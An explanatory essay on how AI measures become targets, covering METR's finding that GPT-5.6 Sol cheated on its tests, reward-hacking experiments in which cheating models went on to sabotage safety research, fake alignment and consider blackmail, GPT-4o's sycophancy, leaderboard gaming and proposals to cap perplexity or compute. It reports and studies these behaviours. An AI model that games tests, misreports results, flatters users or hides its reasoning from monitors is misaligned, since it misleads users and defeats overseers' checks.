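Finally, people can keep changing the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into several rounds, with fresh human feedback for each, should raise the final gold score in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from one round to four would therefore help as much as going from four to sixteen, but the extra rounds wouldn't remove regressional error.

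Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can guarantee improvement if it always covers the attributes that matter most at the time. The robot must also not waste resources, because if it might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Finally, it must change the world slowly enough for people to react and must not interfere with their ability to correct it.

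## What has happened when AI output numbers became targets?

Since 2025, several measures of AI have become targets. AI models have learned to exploit the tests that developers train them on, companies have competed for places in a public ranking, and employers have ranked their staff by token use. Some of these measures were poor from the start, but others worked until someone attached a reward to them, and removing the reward may be enough to fix those.

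### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest and most capable model, before its release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting flaws in the test or using methods the task doesn't allow. In some cases, Sol got information about the expected answers that it wasn't supposed to have.

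METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

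The estimates differ so much because a moderate change in success rates produces a large change in the horizon. With a β of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon completes 55% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon completes 89%. Scoring about a third of the attempts at such tasks differently therefore corresponds to a 24-fold difference in the horizon.

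Sol was probably about as capable as the best models of the time. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that it wasn't far ahead of them, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. So Sol's score was inflated without a collapse in its ability, but the best-known test could no longer measure how capable it was.

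Sol probably learned during reinforcement learning to do whatever the scoring software accepts, and carried the habit into METR's test. Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained it to do well on METR's tasks. It behaved similarly in ordinary work. When OpenAI had Sol redo real coding tasks from its employees, in about 1 of every 400 it did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks a week could expect about 25 such incidents a week. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the absolute rates as low, but says that Sol goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

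Clearer instructions may not prevent reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models from several developers cheated on its tasks even though they disavowed cheating when asked about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports that the rate of reward hacking in one such test was 80% with the original instructions and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

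### From cheating to sabotage

Reward hacking during training can inflate a score and also lead to other harmful behavior. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests the models could cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts how the models that learned to cheat also started to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their training, although the tests rewarded none of this.

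The most reliable remedy in that study, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but their misconduct didn't spread, probably because cheating with permission doesn't teach a model that it is a rule-breaker.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave the model hints about getting past them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time. Their scores were therefore close to perfect but contained almost no information about their programming ability.

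The researchers then tested for unrelated misconduct. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. On a combined scale, where higher is worse, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five training runs. Models that received the inoculating instruction scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Repairing the tests also worked, because the models then had nothing to exploit.

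Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. Inoculation prompting also has a mixed record, since another team repeated Anthropic's work and found no measurable benefit.

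These tests were rigged with hints, so they can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training. But *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found a link between cheating and other misconduct. It tracked a warning sign of reward hacking, measured only on coding tasks, during training. The sign explained 77% of the variation in how often the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and it started to rise about 45 training steps before the rate of harmful answers did. A developer who trains agents to raise a count of finished tasks therefore risks causing other misconduct, as well as getting a wrong count, if the agents can fake finishing.

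### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

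A small shift in weights can change which answers training favours, just as it can reverse a ranking of models on a combined index. An honest answer that wins when approval counts for 10% of the reward may lose to a flattering one when it counts for 30%, even though the main signal still prefers honesty. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.)

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a reasonable measure before they became a reward. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company could learn from reading those complaints without using them as a reward. The mistake was rewarding approval, because people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

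OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the problem. The update did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

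OpenAI afterwards added tests for flattery and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. The harm came from flattery, which nobody had been measuring, and not from any weakness in the models' mathematics or coding.

Training can amplify much odder preferences. MIRI's overview describes a reward model at OpenAI that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train new models, and several of its models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

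### Twenty-seven private entries

User approval can also become a target for a whole company, through a public ranking. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranking gives each model i a strength π and assumes that it beats model j with this probability:

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A model with a strength of 3 should win 75% of its votes against one with a strength of 1. The site turns these strengths into scores of around 1,000 to 1,500, on a scale similar to chess ratings.

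In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place in LMArena's ranking. Meta had entered an experimental version that, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The publicly released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customized for human preference.

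The released model was still respectable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models then on Epoch's capability index. The original ranking greatly overstated Meta's progress, but the 32nd place might have understated it, since many models had nearly the same score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10. To see how much chance could affect a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

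LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but the ranking still placed one copy well above the other. The top of such a table can depend on differences that hardly matter to users, since a 17-point lead on the chess scale means winning about 52% of votes.

A developer's gain from repeated entries depends on the number of votes. Each score in the experiment had a margin of error of about 20 points (a standard error of about 10). If a developer entered 27 identical models, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and noted that the gain disappears as new votes come in after the release.

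LMArena also argued that choosing the version people like best is a real improvement. It was quoted in The Decoder as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is a fair defence as long as people's votes reflect what is good for them, but users who tried the flattering GPT-4o update had liked it too. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own product and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

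The site has since changed some of its rules. Under the 30 April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model's pre-release score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. These rules deal with the Llama 4 case and with lucky scores, but developers may still test several private versions and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

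### Employees ranked by tokens

In early 2026, some technology companies began to treat heavy token use as a sign of a good employee, a practice that became known as "tokenmaxxing". An employee at Meta built a ranking of about 85,000 colleagues, called "Claudeonomics". *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 24 million tokens per person per day, or roughly 18 million words, far more than anyone could check.

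Some of the token use was padding. The Decoder reports that some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several said they feared managers were watching it anyway. So a number can become a target without any official reward if employees suspect it affects how they are judged.

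In The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, a Microsoft engineer who worried about job security describes asking an AI questions that the company's documentation could have answered ten times faster, and having it build prototypes of features just to throw them away.

The case for these rankings, as Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg, was that people rarely change how they work without a push. He also thought the rankings unhealthy. DORA, a research programme on software teams, agrees that a token ranking can get employees to rethink how they work, but calls it a mistake to capture productivity in a single metric. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive as a result. Even if that is true, a colleague who spends as much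 will not necessarily become as productive.

Some of the most vocal praise for heavy token use came from companies that profit from it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips that produce the tokens, said that something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

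Companies stopped encouraging heavy AI use because it cost too much. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Before the cap, a senior Uber executive had said that productivity gains weren't clear enough to justify the cost (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta and AT&T had also limited their employees' use and that Amazon had dropped its ranking.

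Microsoft followed in August with new limits on employee AI use, Moore (2026) reported in *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'*. This was about six months after Nadella's remark about optimizing for tokens per watt per dollar. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reported that some employees had been spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month, compared with a median of $300 among the small share of staff the figures covered.

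Token use was the wrong measure even before anyone gamed it, because tokens are an input. Employees can use more of them without any customer or colleague having to accept the result. Accepted code changes are harder to fake. When the software company ordered its developers to double theirs, the developers did produce more code, but that doesn't show how much the code was worth to users.

A spending cap is also a target, and it too applies regardless of whether the spending is useful. Suppose one engineer spends $3,000 a month on tokens and saves 60 hours of work worth $100 an hour, while another spends $1,000 on prototypes that get thrown away. A cap of $1,500 halves the first engineer's budget and doesn't affect the second's. Unlike a ranking by token use, though, a cap limits how much the company can lose.

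### How well the defences have worked

Developers can penalize cheating during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several remedies in a small open model that had already learned to cheat from its training examples. Penalizing each detected case reduced reward hacking while real performance kept improving. Reward hacking also fell on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing the bad examples beforehand also worked well, and both remedies preserved real performance better than inoculation prompting. But they require a way to tell real successes from faked ones, which is harder for a legal brief than for a puzzle with a known answer.

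Testing a model on questions kept out of its training can show whether an improvement is general. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a small model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival on Arena-style questions when trained without this data, and 49.9% when it made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the model had improved on Arena-style questions without becoming more knowledgeable. LMArena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the comparisons, so the size of the gain on Chatbot Arena itself is uncertain.

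Held-out tests fail if the questions leak or repeat. Visitors to Chatbot Arena repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 requests word for word in January, which gives an advantage to developers who have the old requests. A newer danger, shown by GPT-5.6 Sol, is that an agent that can explore the computer it runs on may find the hidden tests itself. The questions therefore have to be kept out of the agent's reach as well as its training data.

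Human grading has worked well when experts had time to look closely, and badly when it relied on quick votes. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but they had no power to stop the release. Users in the same trial approved of it. Votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena helped put a chatty version of Llama 4 in second place.

Testers can correct for features they know sway a grader. Since 2024, the site's operators have offered a ranking that adjusts for answer length, headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024). With this adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 dropped from second place to fifth, so these features accounted for only part of its advantage over the released version.

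OpenAI now also adjusts scores on its health benchmark, HealthBench, for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the items on the checklist. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

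The older model is almost nine points better on the raw score but six points worse on the adjusted score. A developer that trained for the raw score would have had good reason to make its models long-winded. The adjustment could reward answers that are too short, which is presumably one reason OpenAI doesn't mention it in the models' instructions.

Using several measures makes a flaw in any one of them less likely to mislead people. METR could tell that a 270-hour horizon was implausible only because it had other benchmarks to compare it with. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes against hand-scored tasks, other benchmarks and its staff's impressions, which broadly agreed with it. But extra measures help only if they cover different things. OpenAI had many evaluations of GPT-4o but missed the model's flattery because none of them tested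 for it.

New measures also bring new flaws. In June 2026, Arena began ranking agents by what happens in real sessions, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the agent. One measure, steerability, was how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose a careful model makes two mistakes and fixes one, while a careless model makes twenty and fixes sixteen. The careless model would score higher, 80% to 50%, despite leaving four mistakes unfixed rather than one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site corrected the formula on 30 September, so that getting things right the first time now counts.

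Finally, a model's scorers can be different people from its trainers. METR's evaluation of Sol is an imperfect example, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

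The same separation matters inside a company. OpenAI reads the reasoning its models write before they answer, but avoids rewarding or punishing them for it, because that could teach them to hide their intentions. METR credits this restraint, along with OpenAI's monitoring of its own use of the model, with making Sol's cheating so easy to see. METR would worry more about a future model that seemed to cheat much less, because it might only have learned not to get caught.

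## What would it mean to set policy by a capability number?

Companies dropped their token rankings within months, once the bills arrived. A government that picks a bad number may take much longer to notice, because the officials who report the number also depend on it for their careers. Some public bodies and AI companies now want a capability number to rise as fast as possible, while others want to stop it from passing an agreed level.

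### Targets for adoption, tokens and computing

China has the most ambitious targets of the first kind. In August 2025 its State Council published opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to bring AI into six areas, including science, industry and public services. The document calls for "new-generation intelligent terminals" (such as phones with built-in AI), AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It gives no formula for calculating that rate.

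A target like this rewards installation. A phone maker that puts an assistant on every new handset raises the rate even if the owners never open it, and a city can give every office an agent while the clerks work as before. Counting only regular users would help, but someone who asks for recipes would still count as much as a doctor who uses AI to find a tumour that had been missed.

There is still a reasonable case for the target. The larger gains may come only after workplaces reorganize, as happened with electric motors, and a government push might shorten the delay. The rate also can't exceed 100%, which limits how far anyone can inflate it.

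China's token count has no such ceiling. The country's National Data Administration put daily use at more than 30 trillion tokens in mid-2025, and a year later it had passed 500 trillion. Officials present the count as a sign of progress, though it isn't a target with a deadline. Provincial officials could easily start chasing it, as Amazon's employees did with their token ranking, and long-winded answers and failed attempts would then count as success.

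Britain chose computing as its measure. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, recommends expanding the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers, at least 20-fold by 2030, and the government agreed. University researchers do lack computing, and an auditor can check how many machines the state has bought. But idle machines count toward the target as much as busy ones. Better chips also make the target easier to meet. If the computing a dollar buys keeps growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, a given sum will buy about seven times as much in 2030 as in 2025. The government could then buy 20 times as much computing for less than three times the money.

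### Chandeliers by weight

The Soviet Union set gross output targets for decades, and these targets raised output. Steel production grew from about 4 million tonnes in 1928 to about 18 million in 1940. In the same period, the state took grain from peasants to meet its procurement quotas, and millions died in the famine of 1932 to 1933.

In *The Soviet Economy* (1961), the economist Alec Nove described how mills with targets in tonnes made sheet steel too heavy, because orders for thin sheet put their plans at risk. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were, for the same reason, making the heaviest chandeliers they could.

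Planners also measured gross output in roubles. This figure included the value of materials a factory had bought, so a coat made from expensive cloth counted for more than an equally good coat made from cheap cloth. Token counts have the same flaw because they treat an input as part of the product.

Planners usually based the next target on the last result, so a manager who beat the target by 20% could expect a higher one the next year. Many managers therefore hid how much their factories could produce. A ministry that raised a province's AI quota after every good year would give the province's officials the same reason to hold back.

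Gross targets worked best for standard goods that the state wanted in bulk, such as steel. Some AI output is like that, including transcription to a fixed standard. Most of the work that companies want from agents is more like the chandeliers, whose weight is a poor guide to whether anyone wants them.

### A limit on how well models predict

The proposal to cap a capability number came from OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also called for comparing models by perplexity.

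Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over tokens of ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss, or log-perplexity, of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

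Pachocki reasons that most of what AI systems can do comes from training them to predict text, or equivalently to compress it, and that later methods mainly make use of the resulting intelligence. Surprising new abilities should therefore appear as loss falls, even if nobody knows which abilities to test for. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well, partly because models will more often detect when they are being tested.

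He therefore proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He gives the example of a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

OpenAI's own data suggest that there isn't much time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

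The apparent speed-up could be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample from its own codebase, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the company admits the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it.

A week after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed such limits and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

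### The same loss, 15 points apart

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

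First, loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's examples, which compare loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

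GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so if the two scales are similar, a loss limit would have missed more than a year of progress. A limit of 0.90 would also have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

This gap extends beyond the four models. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training.

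Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. A company under a limit wants its loss to look high, and it can easily make a model slightly worse at one kind of text. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on a LessWrong post about the proposal, thinks a developer could raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

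David Manheim, who helped write the classification of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, replies in his post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures. He agrees that a company could trivially manipulate it by deliberately sabotaging its result on a known set of text.

Manheim's own complaint is that loss per token doesn't compare companies fairly, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The first has a loss per token of 0.92. The second has 0.71, so it looks close to Pachocki's danger zone although it is no better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this. OpenAI employees quickly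 answered that an adjustment was easy and that the post wasn't a specific proposal. Manheim accepts that the wording allows for an adjustment, but thinks a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

Even on the same text, a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have lower perplexity while being less accurate. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The cautious one gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 40% on the other, so it gets nine right with an average loss of 0.55. The confident one gives the right answer a probability of 99% on eight questions and 40% on the other two, so it gets only eight right, but its loss is 0.19.

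Kaplan's third drawback is that developers who can't lower the loss any further can still improve their models with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, which probably began in reinforcement learning, gives this worry some support. A cap on loss could therefore lead to models that are equally capable but harder to trust.

The two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wrote "and other measurements", which could include an index that registers reinforcement learning. Kaplan wants to track several measures, including models' ability to evade monitoring, and to share data with OpenAI. He also concedes that Anthropic's evidence is preliminary and that there isn't yet a reliable science of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither company has proposed a formula for combining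 the measures into a limit.

### Capping the computing instead

Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing than capability. He argues that a company that stops at a capability limit can keep finding better training methods, and progress may jump when someone uses them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest capping the computing that companies spend on making AI more capable, while exempting some safety research and services for outside customers. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the cap, so they would rather count some harmless work as "capabilities" than miss work that speeds up AI.

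A compute cap also misses some gains in capability, because better methods get more capability out of the same amount of computing. One commenter quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase prefers perplexity for that reason.

A measure written into law can quickly become outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws are based on the assumption that more pretraining is the path to better AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. He cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. A year later, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than ever. A regulator would have needed pretraining measures to detect that progress, as well as other measures to detect the gains from reasoning models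 such as o1.

### Twice as fast as what?

Some safety rules depend on how fast AI improves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold if two conditions hold. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI doing the research, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

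METR's staff took eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure how fast the company was improving its models. They concluded that in October 2026 it was probably improving them on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range for this estimate.

| How METR estimated the speed-up | Result |
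|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of AECI scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on choices about the analysis that the word "twice" doesn't specify. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

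The choice of baseline matters just as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger argues that OpenAI was responsible for most of this speed-up, and that Anthropic's progress didn't double in speed until late 2025. If that doubling came from the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, then Anthropic was catching up, and AI's contribution to research didn't necessarily cause it. METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain and accepts that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

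Anyone setting a threshold also has to specify whether it applies to employees' speed or to the company's overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which is consistent with the company's progress only doubling. Cotra estimates that doubling progress without extra computing requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments, so if labour and computing matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. She puts the figure at about ten once the easiest discoveries are gone. A company that used its employees' speed as the trigger would therefore have crossed a threshold of "two" much earlier than one that used overall progress.

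Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had affected its findings. Even the public part relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

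Anthropic's reports on its own threshold are a reason for outside checks. In the spring METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence that AI couldn't yet automate research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had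 already crossed the threshold.

None of this shows bad faith, since an estimate of 1.97 is below 2. But with a sharp threshold, a small difference in the estimate can determine whether the company has to act, and that company currently controls most of the data.

Measures of pace can also conflict. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, while Epoch's index and another capability index show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use more output tokens. A rule triggered by a sudden change in pace would have taken effect only if it was based on OpenAI's loss.

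### Four hours in a hospital

England's health service has long had to keep certain numbers within limits. In the 2000s the government told hospitals to admit, treat or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours and set maximum waits for planned operations. Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs.

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Carol Propper and colleagues compared waiting times in England with those in Scotland, which didn't have the same target regime. They found that England's target cut waits for planned treatment without any apparent harm to other care.

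Hospitals and ambulance services also gamed the limits. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how ambulance services changed recorded response times that were just over the limit. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

The four-hour limit distorted medical decisions but probably also saved lives. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated its effect from the unusual number of patients whose visits ended just before the limit. Hospitals admitted more patients to wards, at extra cost, but affected patients waited 19 minutes less and their death rate fell by 14%. Someone who looked only at the suspicious cluster of visits ending just before four hours might have called the policy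 a failure.

Emergency patients benefit directly from shorter waits, which helps explain why the limit on waiting times worked despite the gaming. Pretraining loss is less closely tied to the harm its cap is meant to prevent. Predicting text well does not itself harm anyone, and the danger depends on what else the model can do and how well people can control it.

### Errors at the top and errors at the limit

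Overestimates do the harm when a government tries to maximize a capability number, but when it caps the number, underestimates are the danger because they can let through a model that exceeds the cap. Under a cap, an overestimate only delays a model, though the delay could do serious harm if the model would have helped to find a medicine.

If a policy caps a model's test score, the regulator can allow for random error by adding a safety margin. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A company that builds ten equally capable models and submits the one with the lowest score will get a result about 8 points too low on average. A regulator who expects this can set the limit 8 points lower. A similar correction doesn't help a ministry that funds the highest-scoring project, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

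A margin works less well when a developer can deliberately widen the gap it has to cover. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is already almost twice that margin, and further reinforcement learning could widen it. Lowering the loss limit enough to allow for a wider gap might block most new models, including safe ones.

A cap distorts behaviour less than a target in one respect: a company well below the limit has no reason to manipulate its result, while a province with a token target gains from every extra token. But near the limit the pressure to manipulate can be severe, as it was for hospital staff when a patient's wait approached four hours.

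Regulators can also require a model to stay within several limits at once, so that manipulating one measure isn't enough to pass. With a minimum loss of 0.90 and a maximum AECI of 140, the loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the index limit would have stopped o1 and o3, and only GPT-4o would have passed. However, adding limits also causes more false alarms. If each of four measures wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent, together they block about 19%.

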